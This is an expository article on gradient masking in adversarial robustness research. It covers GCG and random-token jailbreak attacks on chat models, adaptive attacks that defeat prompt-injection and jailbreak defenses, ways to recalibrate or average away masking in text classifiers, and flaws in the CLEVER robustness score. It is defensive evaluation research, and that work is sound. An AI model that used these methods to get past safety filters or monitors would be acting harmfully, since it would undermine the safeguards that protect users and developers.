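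In Howe and colleagues' main tests on undefended models, RandomToken had up to 1,280 draws. GCG had ten rounds on three tasks, also totaling 1,280 candidates, and only two rounds on the other three. They treat GCG as the stronger attack. Training small models against RandomToken lowered GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, ran the same two attacks against several defenses, with up to 500 draws for RandomToken and ten rounds for GCG. The table gives success rates on 100 IMDB reviews. R2D2 trains on texts produced by GCG. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) changes the embeddings during training, and latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the model's internal representations. LAT-ReFT is the team's more efficient version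 of LAT.

| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B: random | Llama-3.1-8B: GCG | Qwen2.5-3B: random | Qwen2.5-3B: GCG | Pythia-1.4B: random | Pythia-1.4B: GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 73% | 97% |
| R2D2 | 8% | 58% | 7% | 35% | 5% | 19% |
| CAT | 1% | 8% | 3% | 35% | 4% | 19% |
| LAT | 0% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 1% | 14% |
| LAT-ReFT | 5% | 15% | 38% | 26% | 14% | 33% |

Without a defense, the two larger models were so easy to fool that random tokens did almost as well as GCG. Against most defenses, GCG succeeded several times as often as RandomToken. Severe masking should have removed that advantage, so these defenses probably left much of the gradient's useful information intact. Including tests on spam detection and password matching, GCG did better than RandomToken in 20 of 23 comparisons and tied in two.

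The exception is Qwen with LAT-ReFT, where random tokens succeeded on 38% of reviews and GCG on 26%. Masking could produce this pattern, but He and colleagues tentatively suggest two other causes. The random tokens may cover a wider range of changes than the training did, and they seem to exploit the model's tendency to mistake negative reviews for positive ones. With only 100 reviews, chance could also explain part of the gap.

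GCG's advantage over RandomToken comes partly from differences other than the gradient. GCG keeps good tokens from one round to the next, whereas RandomToken replaces all ten each time. In the experiments by He and colleagues, GCG could also try more than twice as many candidates. To isolate the gradient's contribution, researchers would need to run GCG with a random shortlist and test the same number of candidates.

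### Attacking the text directly

Gradient-guided search can beat random tokens and still be a poor choice against a defended chat model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks (users' attempts to get a model to break its developer's rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). The original evaluations of most of these defenses found attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks and raised the rate above 90% for most of the defenses.

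They used four types of attack: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, search, and human-written prompts. Their search attack is a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests the changes. The 2018 genetic search worked on the same principle but could only swap single words.

Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend the other three kinds of attack, which work directly on text. Like Rando and colleagues, they point to the vast, discrete space of possible prompts, and they add that small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. Another drawback is the number of queries. By their count, GCG takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, to optimize 20 tokens.

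These reasons are the same as those given for classifiers and do not depend on masking. Two of the defenses, for example, change only the prompt. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Neither changes the model's parameters, so there is little reason to think they mask its gradient. On a standard set of fixed attacks, success rates were as low as 1%, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses.

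The gradient-based attack did almost as well as reinforcement learning against RPO, a defense that adds optimized protective text to the prompt. It succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defense, so their results can't be used to rank the four types of attack. In 2026, researchers used AI agents to improve gradient-guided attacks on language models, so the weakness of these attacks may be temporary.

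## Can a defense blind a substitution search too?

A defense can mislead a substitution search by distorting the scores that guide it. It can make the scores nearly constant, so candidates are hard to tell apart, or add random noise, so bad candidates can rank above good ones. An attacker who sees the logits can easily recover the differences between nearly constant scores. Noise takes many more queries to overcome, and current attacks can't measure how much of the resulting robustness is real.

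### Extreme confidence

Raina and colleagues tested nearly constant scores on DeBERTa, a classifier from the same family as BERT. They trained it to label film-review sentences from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset as positive or negative, then ran four attacks that don't need the gradient. TextFooler, probability-weighted word saliency (PWWS) and BAE swap words, and DeepWordBug changes characters.

To make the trained classifier overconfident, they divided its logits by a very small temperature, which raised its average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98%. A very large temperature made it underconfident, with an average confidence of 50.00007%. Changing the temperature doesn't change any predicted label, so a text that fools the ordinary classifier also fools the other two. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

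| Classifier | No attack | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Overconfident | 89.0% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Underconfident | 89.0% | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |

Making the model overconfident tripled its accuracy under TextFooler without removing any adversarial examples. The gain in percentage points depends on the data. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.6% to 84.8%, but on a set of tweets labeled by emotion it rose only from 5.8% to 16.6%.

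TextFooler and PWWS both start by ranking words by how much each affects the classifier's score. Raina and colleagues compared the rankings from the ordinary and overconfident classifiers and found average correlations of only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 means the same order. They treat the change in score as a rough gradient for text, so they consider this mismatch a form of gradient masking.

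Rounding probably explains much of the disagreement. With two classes, temperature would not change the order of the words if the arithmetic were exact. But many of an overconfident classifier's probabilities round to exactly 1, as in the earlier example with a margin of 80, so the words tie. With more than two classes, temperature can reorder the words even without rounding, because it changes how much each of the other classes counts.

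Rounding may also explain why underconfidence protected the film-review classifier so much less. Just above 0.5, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so about a dozen of them fit between 0.5 and the average confidence of 0.5000007. Rounding makes the scores coarse, but a search can still distinguish many candidates.

### Overconfidence by accident

A developer can produce the same effect by accident. Raina and colleagues first noticed it while adapting a 2023 adversarial training method from images to text. The method seemed to work very well, with 56.5% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, but the classifier was almost 100% confident in nearly every answer.

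They traced the overconfidence to gradient normalization, which rescales the gradient to the same length in every training update. When they replaced it with gradient clipping, which shortens only unusually long gradients, average confidence fell from 99.97% to 97.2%. Adding normalization to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 47.2%.

The paper shows that normalization causes overconfidence but doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that texts the classifier already gets right produce small gradients. Normalization gives a batch of such texts as much weight as a batch the classifier gets wrong, so training keeps pushing the logits apart.

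Adversarial training with projected gradient descent on the embeddings gave 19.9% accuracy under TextFooler without normalization and 58.0% with it. A developer comparing defenses who tested only the version with normalization could easily credit adversarial training with a gain of 40 percentage points, when it had contributed about 2.

### How an attacker recalibrates

An attacker who sees the logits can divide them by a chosen temperature, $T_a$, before computing the probabilities. They then run the search on the rescaled scores and submit the resulting texts to the unmodified classifier. Raina and colleagues tried two ways of choosing $T_a$.

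**Calibration on ordinary texts** makes the confidence fit the classifier's actual accuracy. The attacker collects labeled texts $x_i$ with correct classes $c_i$, records the logits, and chooses

$$T_a = \arg\min_T \sum_i -\log p(c_i \mid x_i; T)$$

This penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so an overconfident classifier gets a $T_a$ above 1. The attacker needs to query each text only once and can do the rest offline.

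In **optimization against an attack**, the attacker looks for the temperature at which the classifier is least accurate under attack. The attacker runs DeepWordBug on a set of labeled texts at one temperature, measures the accuracy, and then tries another. Accuracy is high at both extremes of confidence and lowest somewhere between them, so a standard search that keeps narrowing the interval can find the minimum. This takes far more queries because each temperature requires a new round of attacks.

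| Classifier and recalibration | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, none | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| … calibrated | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| … optimized | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.9% | 21.1% |
| Underconfident, none | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| … calibrated | 31.5% | 21.9% | 27.6% | 31.5% |
| … optimized | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.9% | 22.0% |
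| Trained with normalization, none | 33.7% | 47.2% | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| … calibrated | 32.4% | 18.8% | 21.4% | 21.1% |

Calibration removed almost all of the apparent robustness of both overconfident classifiers. It did not reduce the real robustness of the version of adversarial training without normalization, which stayed at 19.9% under TextFooler.

Calibration failed on the underconfident classifier, whose average confidence was still 50.00004% afterwards. Raina and colleagues suggest that gradient descent struggles to find the right temperature because it lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1. A rough calculation supports this explanation, since a confidence of 50.00007% corresponds to a margin of about 0.000003, and the attacker therefore has to enlarge the logits roughly a millionfold. Optimizing the temperature against an attack did find a value that worked.

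Both methods assume access to the logits. Exact probabilities for all classes also work, because the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between the two logits divided by the defender's temperature. Even when the scaled margin is 80, the wrong class's probability is $1.8\times10^{-35}$, which a 32-bit number can store, so an attacker could still use it to measure progress. If the service rounds its probabilities to four decimal places, this one becomes zero, and the attacker cannot recover the lost information by rescaling with any temperature.

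### Transfer attacks and high-temperature training

An attacker might try to avoid the bad scores by building adversarial texts on an ordinary classifier and transferring them to the defended one. Raina and colleagues did this against the classifier from the 2023 training method.

| Attack on that classifier | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 39.2% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
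| Transferred from an ordinary classifier | 48.9% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 48.5% |
| Direct, after calibration | 31.8% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Transfer did better than the direct attack in three of four cases, which is a warning sign of masking. It was still much less effective than the recalibrated attack, perhaps because texts that barely fool one model are less likely to fool another. A tester who relied on transfer alone would have overestimated this classifier's accuracy by 17 to 34 percentage points.

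Raina and colleagues also looked for a benefit that recalibration could not remove. They trained classifiers with the logits divided by 200, much as in defensive distillation but without a second network, and calibrated them before attacking. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler, from 21.4% to 31.5% under PWWS and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug. Accuracy without an attack fell by one percentage point.

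They tentatively suggest that high-temperature training pushes the logits of different classes further apart, so an attacker must shift them more to change the answer. This explanation is incomplete, because multiplying all logits by the same number changes no answer. Training must also have changed which texts the classifier gets wrong, or made them harder for these attacks to find. Still, the gain under TextFooler was 8 percentage points, compared with the illusory 37 points from changing the temperature after training.

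### Random noise inside the model

Randomness in a model is harder for an attacker to undo than overconfidence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) identify randomized models as the main class that defeats gradient-free attacks. These attacks compare a model's outputs for two slightly different inputs, but a randomized model gives different outputs even for the same input.

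Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, built a text defense on this principle. AdvFooler adds fresh random noise to a classifier's hidden layers each time it runs, and needs no retraining. Split the classifier into a first part $h$, which computes a hidden layer, and a second part $g$, which turns that layer into the correct class's score. If each number in the layer receives independent noise of small variance $\nu$, the measured importance of a word has the right average but a variance of about

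$$\nu\left(\lVert\nabla g(h(x))\rVert_2^2 + \lVert\nabla g(h(\tilde{x}))\rVert_2^2\right)$$

where $x$ is the text and $\tilde{x}$ is the text without the word. (The paper's own formula omits the squares.)

The noise can change the attacker's ranking of the words without changing the model's answers, because the score differences between words are much smaller than the drop needed to reach another class. Suppose a text has a score of 0.90. Deleting one word lowers the score to 0.85 and deleting another lowers it to 0.87, and noise typically shifts each score by 0.02. The attacker then puts the two words in the wrong order 24% of the time. To change the answer, the noise would have to lower the score from 0.90 to below 0.50, a shift more than 20 times the typical size.

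Averaging reduces the noise. If the attacker runs each text 16 times and averages the results, the typical error falls to a quarter and the chance of ranking texts in the wrong order falls to 0.2%. Hoang and colleagues tested this on a BERT classifier for AG News, using TextFooler and TextBugger (which changes both words and characters). They limited the number of queries to 50 times the length of the text.

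| Classifier and attack | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| AdvFooler | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| … with averaging, same number of queries | 72.2% | 70.2% |
| … with averaging, ten times as many queries | 40.5% | 41.0% |

With the original query limit, averaging made the attacks much less effective, because they used up their queries before finding an adversarial text. With ten times as many queries, averaging removed about two thirds of the protection. Hoang and colleagues conclude that averaging has limited practical value against AdvFooler. These results also show that most of the protection came from the query limit.

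An attacker with white-box access can switch off the noise. When Hoang and colleagues ran HotFlip on the randomized AG News classifier, its accuracy was 60.8%. When they ran HotFlip on the same classifier without noise and then tested the resulting texts on the randomized one, the randomized classifier's accuracy fell to 48.3%. The noise had kept HotFlip from finding some adversarial examples that worked even with the noise on.

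### Random changes to the text

Other defenses alter the text before the classifier reads it, which may undo the attacker's changes or confuse the search. In *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) measured the accuracy of a BERT classifier trained on SST-2, using random synonym swaps as a defense. In one test, they altered only the finished adversarial texts. In the other, they altered every text the attack sent to the classifier.

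| Attack | No defense | Finished texts altered | Every query altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 36.2% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 11.8% | 35.2% | 68.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 19.8% | 68.5% | 63.6% |

Altering the finished texts cannot disrupt the search because the search has already ended, so the gain in that column comes from adversarial texts that stop working when a few words change. For the two word-swapping attacks, altering every query added another 15 to 33 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the random changes, which distorted the word rankings. DeepWordBug did slightly better when it could see the effect of the alterations.

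Translating a text into another language and back was the best defense against finished TextFooler texts, with 76.6% accuracy. It was the worst when the attack could query the defended classifier, with 36.0%, which is no better than having no defense. Wang and colleagues explain that the translation model is itself a neural network that the attack can exploit. A defense that works well against finished adversarial texts may therefore give no protection against a search that can query the defended classifier.

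They also tried averaging the scores over several randomly altered copies. This lowered accuracy under attack by only 2 to 7 percentage points across four datasets, against a version of the defense that also included a detector for unnatural text. They give three reasons why averaging works less well than on images: there are only finitely many acceptable texts, the search does not follow a gradient that averaging could repair, and few texts keep fooling the classifier when their words change at random. The last reason would mean the defense is genuinely robust. But they also mention the limited number of queries, which can matter a lot, as Hoang and colleagues' results show.

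### Voting over altered copies

A defense can classify many altered copies of a text and return the majority answer. Voting makes the answer more stable but makes the effects of small edits harder to see. If all 50 copies get the same label, deleting an unimportant word and deleting a fairly important one may both leave the vote at 50 to 0.

Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, took unusual care not to benefit from hiding scores from the attacker. Their defense, RSMI, adds noise to the hidden layers and blanks out words that strongly influence the answer. It normally takes a vote of five runs and, if the result is not clear enough, a second vote of 50 copies of the input with different words blanked out. For their main experiments, they replaced the second vote with an average of the logits. They reasoned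 that votes would hide the scores that TextFooler and PWWS need and could give "a false impression about the robustness of RSMI."

In an appendix, they report what voting would have added. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler.

| Dataset | BERT: average | BERT: vote | RoBERTa: average | RoBERTa: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 56.4% | 77.2% | 73.4% | 81.9% |
| AG News | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74.1% | 86.1% |
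| QNLI | 41.2% | 63.6% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

Voting would have raised the results by 8.5 to 22.4 percentage points, and Moon and colleagues still recommend using it in practice against attackers who need scores. Even the lower figures may somewhat overstate RSMI's robustness, because RSMI is still random when it averages logits, and the attacks did not average over repeated queries.

Moon and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that blanks out words at random and averages over $k$ copies. With two words blanked out, attacks succeeded 76.6% of the time when $k$ was 1 and 96.3% when $k$ was 50. Averaging over more copies gives the attacker cleaner feedback, and most of the protection disappears. They conclude that random blanking had mainly obstructed the attack rather than made the model more robust.

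*Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, by Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), describes a defense that classifies random samples, each containing 30% of a text's words, and takes a vote. An attack usually changes few words, so many samples contain few of the changed words. They assume the attacker has a copy of the classifier, uses it to build an adversarial text, and submits only the final version to the real service. The table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler.

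| How the attacker built the texts | Where they were tried | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the plain classifier | Plain classifier | 1% | 19% |
| On the plain classifier | Defended classifier | 74% | 76% |
| On the defended classifier | Same run that ended the attack | 18% | 48% |
| On the defended classifier | Defended classifier, new samples | 80% | 81% |

An attacker who knew about the defense and used it to guide the search did worse than one who ignored it. Rusert and Srinivasan see this as evidence that the defense gives misleading feedback. The third row helps explain why the guided search did worse. It often stopped at a text that had fooled the vote through a lucky draw of samples, and that text then failed on a new set.

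A better attack would test a promising text several times before accepting it, so these figures don't show how well the defense would resist an attacker who understood it. The rows are also only roughly comparable, since the attacks that ignored the defense used 1,000 texts and 100 samples per vote, while those guided by it used 100 texts and 30 samples because each query took so much computation.

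### Randomized defenses for chat models

The same difficulty appears with current language models. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) built an attack called I²-GCG to find out how weak existing defenses are. Despite its name, it drops the gradient from GCG and tries token substitutions directly, running each one through the whole defended system. On Llama-3-8B with a filter for unnatural text, this search succeeded 88.0% of the time after 100 steps. Using the gradient to choose candidates lowered the success rate to 42.7%, though results varied widely between runs.

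They attacked three chat models with 50 harmful requests each, allowing up to 500 steps, and counted how often the model still refused.

| Defense | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four deterministic defenses | 0% | 0–2% | 0% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Random blanking of tokens | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| Random changes to characters (SmoothLLM) | 62% | 68% | 64% |

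Chen and colleagues doubt that randomness makes a defenseless model fairly robust, as the results suggest. They argue that true robustness should be low because the attacker may add 20 tokens to the request, enough to change what the whole text appears to ask for. They call the results for random defenses very loose upper limits on robustness and suspect that the attack missed many adversarial examples. Gradient masking cannot explain why it missed them, because the attack uses no gradient.

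They also computed certified bounds, which prove that no allowed change to an input alters the answer. With random token replacement, a safety detector based on GPT-4o was provably robust to changes in about 2 tokens on average. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, with changes allowed only in a region after the request, the average was 6.4 tokens. The attack failed with 20 tokens, but the bounds fall well short of that, so nobody knows whether the defenses hold in the wide range between.

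They argue that robustness must be low, which is plausible but not measured. A text that changes a request's apparent meaning to a detector would also have to make the chat model answer the original request, and do both while random changes damage the text.

### What a label-only attacker can still do

If a service hides its scores or makes them useless, an attacker can use the labels instead. Hoang and colleagues mention the extreme case of a service that returns the same score with every answer, which would defeat every attack that needs scores. The service would still have as many adversarial examples as before.

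Changing the temperature has no effect on an attacker who uses only labels, because it doesn't change any label. Using only labels does make the attack less efficient, however. In Hoang and colleagues' tests, one label-only attack left an ordinary BERT classifier with 58.3% accuracy.

Noise can also disrupt this kind of attack. The search works back from a heavily changed text toward the original until the label switches back, so it ends near the boundary between classes, where noise changes labels most easily. AdvFooler raised accuracy under the same attack to 78.8%, 83.3% and 85.7% as the noise increased. Hoang and colleagues ran each final text five times and took the most common answer, so that a single lucky run would not count as a success.

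That rule is strict toward the attacker. A text that fools the classifier in 30% of runs will fail a majority test most of the time, but an attacker who can submit it three times has a 66% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The majority test does not measure this risk, which matters if one harmful message getting past a filter is enough to cause a problem for the service.

If an attack tries ten such texts once each, there is a 97% chance that at least one will appear to work, so an attacker who needs a dependable adversarial text must repeat the test on each promising candidate. Hoang and colleagues did not try repeating tests in a label-only attack on their defense.

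### When does a higher query cost count as protection?

Forcing an attack to use more queries helps if the attacker can't send them freely. Rusert and Srinivasan argue that a website would notice hundreds or thousands of nearly identical texts and block the sender. Raina and colleagues similarly argue that recalibrating a model by fitting a temperature to ordinary texts looks innocent, while optimizing the temperature against an attack does not. But the search that follows recalibration also sends many similar texts, so fitting the temperature to ordinary texts helps the attacker only if the service fails to notice the search.

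The argument depends on the service's monitoring more than on its model. If the service reliably blocks anyone who sends 100 similar texts, it is fairly safe from TextFooler even with an undefended classifier. Randomness adds some protection when the limit is higher or the attacker can spread queries over many accounts. For a news item of about 43 words, Hoang and colleagues' original limit is roughly 2,150 queries, and their larger one is 21,500. AdvFooler kept 50.1% accuracy under TextFooler within the original limit, but averaging reduced it to 41.0% within the larger one.

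Noise increases the number of runs an attacker needs by a factor the attacker can calculate. If the defender doubles the noise, the attacker must average four times as many runs for the same precision. The defender cannot keep doubling it, because too much noise also changes the model's answers to ordinary texts. Hoang and colleagues chose a noise level that aimed to keep the loss of accuracy within about one percentage point, and found that adding more noise eventually reduced protection.

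Defenses also differ in how much they slow down the classifier. AdvFooler made BERT 2.6% slower on a set of film reviews, while two defenses that classify many altered copies of each text took more than 23 times as long as the plain classifier. A service that uses either of those two runs that much slower on every text, including the vast majority that nobody has tampered with.

None of this restrains an attacker who has a copy of the model, which anyone can get if the weights are public. That attacker pays only for computing time, can remove the noise or read the logits directly, and leaves no suspicious queries for the defender to detect. A defender can reasonably report accuracy under attack if the report also states the number of queries and the kind of access allowed, because a figure such as AdvFooler's 50.1% depends on the attacker's budget as much as on the classifier.

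## Why does masking mislead evaluations that run no attack?

An attack-free evaluation estimates a model's robustness from properties such as the size of its gradients. If the model masks its gradients, a score based on them is unreliable for the same reason that a gradient-following attack fails. CLEVER, the best-known score of this kind, can give its highest rating to a classifier that is easy to fool. Such scores have another weakness on text, even without masking, because the gradient around one word poorly predicts the effect of replacing it with another.

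### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose an attack fools an image classifier by moving the image a distance of 0.6. The smallest change that would work, $\Delta_{\min}$, is then at most 0.6, but it could be 0.1. An attack therefore gives an upper bound $\beta_U$, while a promise of safety needs a lower bound $\beta_L$, a distance within which no change works:

$$\beta_L \le \Delta_{\min} \le \beta_U$$

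Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argue in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that when robustness is measured with attacks, the result depends on which attacks are chosen. Existing methods could compute the exact smallest change to an input that alters a network's prediction, but they could take hours for a single input on a network with a few hundred neurons. Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER, which estimates a lower bound on that change and is practical for large networks.

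### How CLEVER works

Let $g(x)$ be the margin between the predicted class and some other class. If the margin is 4 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, the other class cannot win until the input has moved at least 2 units. More generally, no change $\delta$ makes the other class win if

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \min\left(\frac{g(x_0)}{L},\, R\right), \qquad L = \max_{\lVert x-x_0\rVert_p \le R} \lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert_q$$

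where $x_0$ is the original input, $R$ is the radius of the region considered and $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For ordinary straight-line distance, $p$ and $q$ are both 2.

The margin takes one run of the model, but finding $L$ exactly would mean checking the gradient at every point in the region. CLEVER estimates it from a sample:

1. Pick 1,024 random points within distance $R$ of the input and compute the size of the margin's gradient at each.
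2. Keep the largest of these values.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end as the estimate of $L$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record values, allows only three families of distribution for such maxima, and this one has a finite upper end.
5. Divide the margin by the estimate, and cap the result at $R$.

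Repeating the procedure for every other class and taking the smallest result gives a score that covers every wrong class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches are usually enough. On Inception-v3, a large image classifier, each batch took 8.9 seconds on one graphics card, so 500 batches would take about 74 minutes for one image and one target class.

The score is only an estimate of the lower bound given by the theorem. On Inception-v3, with changes measured by straight-line distance, the score was larger than the change found by Carlini and Wagner's attack for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, which would be impossible for a true lower bound. The differences were mostly small, and on two other large networks they affected at most 4% of images.

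Weng and colleagues also scored defensively distilled networks. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average score from 0.072 to 0.130, which they took as evidence that it made the network more resilient. Some of that gain may be real, since the average change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed also rose, from 0.195 to 0.285. But the score rose by 81%, while the change needed rose by only 46%. Overconfidence alone can't explain the difference, because multiplying every logit by 20 multiplies both the margin and its slope by 20, so the score, which is their ratio, stays the same.

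### The staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how to defeat the score with one extra step in front of an ordinary, fragile network. The step rounds each pixel up to the next of $c$ levels:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}$$

With $c = 255$, pixel values of 0.5001 and 0.5010 both become 128/255. This is roughly the precision of an ordinary image file, so the network works as before, and a small change to the picture can still fool it. But $h$ is flat except at its jumps, and a randomly chosen point has no chance of landing on one, so all of CLEVER's sampled gradients are zero. Dividing the margin by a slope of zero gives infinity, so the score goes to its cap, which was 5 in the experiments by Weng and colleagues. Their average score for Inception-v3 with a random target class was 0.47.

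The theorem behind CLEVER doesn't cover the staircase in this example, because it requires a function with a finite largest slope and a staircase with jumps has none. Goodfellow answers this objection by replacing each jump with a narrow ramp. The function then meets the condition, and a sample is less likely to land on a ramp as the ramps get narrower.

The theorem still holds for the version with ramps. If the ramps take up a thousandth of each step, they are 1,000 times as steep as the original slope, so the guaranteed distance shrinks to about a thousandth of its original value, which is too small to be useful. CLEVER, however, misses the ramps and gives a large distance.

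For large images, the ramps have to be extremely narrow. An image in Inception-v3's dataset has 150,528 numbers, and CLEVER samples 512,000 altered copies, so there are about 77 billion chances to hit a ramp. To keep the probability of any hit below 1%, the ramps could take up only about $10^{-13}$ of each step. Ordinary 32-bit numbers are too coarse to represent ramps this narrow, so on a real computer they would turn back into jumps.

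Goodfellow also points out that computers round every result, so any function they compute is either constant or changes in jumps, and never strictly satisfies CLEVER's condition. This is usually harmless, but it can cause problems when a network contains sigmoid units, which squeeze their input into the range from 0 to 1. With a large input, the output rounds to exactly 1 and the slope to 0, as in an overconfident softmax. If this happens throughout a network, CLEVER measures the same flat surface as with the staircase, even though nobody designed the network that way. CLEVER gives no warning of this, so a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the calculation has failed.

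### The reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that such concerns "can be safely eliminated". Their arguments are stronger against some of Goodfellow's cases than against others.

CLEVER uses the logits, so a saturated softmax at the end of the network does not affect it. It therefore avoids the masking caused by defensive distillation and by low temperatures that make classifiers overconfident, but not the masking caused by Goodfellow's sigmoid units, which come before the logits.

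CLEVER also samples many points around the input, so it is likely to get past a misleading gradient that is confined to a small region very close to the input. But a staircase function is flat at practically every point CLEVER could sample, so sampling more of them doesn't help.

For layers without a useful derivative, Weng and colleagues used the same smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues had used for attacks, computing the gradient as if the layer returned its input unchanged. They tested this on a 121-layer image classifier with two such layers, one that reduced each color channel to eight levels and one that applied JPEG compression. The table gives the average score over 100 images.

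| Added layer | Runner-up class as target | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Eight color levels | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The layers no longer inflated the score, so the method works when the tester knows which layer to replace. Goodfellow had already written that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if its user knew what was removing the gradient and could correct it. The reply offers no way to detect masking that the user doesn't know about, which is the harder case. It describes CLEVER as a tool for network designers with white-box access, who can inspect every layer, but masking that arises during training is not in any particular layer.

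Weng and colleagues add that CLEVER computes exact derivatives instead of comparing outputs at nearby points, so it avoids numerical trouble "unless backpropagation fails". Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient, returns zero on a staircase or a saturated sigmoid, which is the failure at issue. The paper also introduces a version of the score that measures curvature, but curvature is zero on flat steps too.

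CLEVER remained in use. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes it as part of a software library for testing models. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) lists it among robustness measures and states that a higher score after a defense means a more resilient network, but Goodfellow's example shows that a higher score does not guarantee this.

### Measuring masking by degree

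Masking can spoil a robustness score, so a separate measure of masking might help show when to distrust the score. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested several such measures on 25 CIFAR-10 image classifiers. Gomes decided which classifiers masked their gradients by looking for known signs, such as a large gap between accuracy under a single-step attack and under AutoAttack. Gomes then judged the measures by how well they tracked this gap, despite being openly unsure about part of the argument for using it.

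One of the two best measures compares the direction of a single gradient step with the overall direction of a ten-step attack. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The second is how much a many-step attack changes direction. The table shows the first measure next to the average gradient size.

| Training | Accuracy, single-step attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Agreement of directions | Gradient size |
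|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.0% | 0% | 0.06 | 0.068 |
| On single-step attacks (large steps) | 77.0% | 0% | 0.07 | 0.742 |
| With gradient clipping | 54.0% | 0% | 0.12 | 0.101 |
| Feature Scatter, a published defense | 71.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 | 0.021 |
| On projected gradient descent | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 | 0.020 |

Gomes counts the middle three networks as masked. Directional agreement is lower for these three than for the last network, but it is just as low for the undefended network. A low value therefore means that a single step is a poor guide, which is also true of many fragile networks whose gradients are not masked. Gomes also notes that normal values depend on the type of network, so a tester needs a robust network of the same type for comparison.

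Gradient size does worse in one respect, because it is almost the same for Feature Scatter and the network trained on projected gradient descent, although only Feature Scatter shows signs of masking. The network trained on single-step attacks has the largest gradients, so a score like CLEVER, which is lower for steep slopes, would probably rate it as fragile, and that rating would be right. Masking inflates such scores when it flattens the surface, whereas a jagged surface makes single-step attacks fail.

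The two best measures need less compute than AutoAttack, but they still run several steps of an attack. Nobody appears to have tested them on text.

### From one word's embedding to another's

One could in principle compute CLEVER at a text's embeddings. Suppose the margin is 4, the slope never exceeds 2 within a distance of 0.5, and the nearest synonym of a word is 1.5 away. With $R = 0.5$, the score is 0.5. The score is correct, but no real word lies within that distance, so it covers no word swaps.

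Raising $R$ to 1.5 brings the synonym into the region, along with many points that match no word. If the slope reaches 20 at one of those points, the score drops to 0.2, although no text could produce that point. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calls such regions "dead space". The score is too narrow at the smaller $R$ and too pessimistic at 1.5, even though the gradients are sound in both cases.

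Masking can also make CLEVER too optimistic for text models. The exact text counterpart of Goodfellow's staircase is a step that replaces any incoming embedding with the nearest one in the model's table. Real text passes through this step unchanged, so the model gives the same outputs, has the same adversarial examples, and is just as vulnerable to a gradient-free substitution search. But small changes to an embedding no longer affect the output, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER gives its top score.

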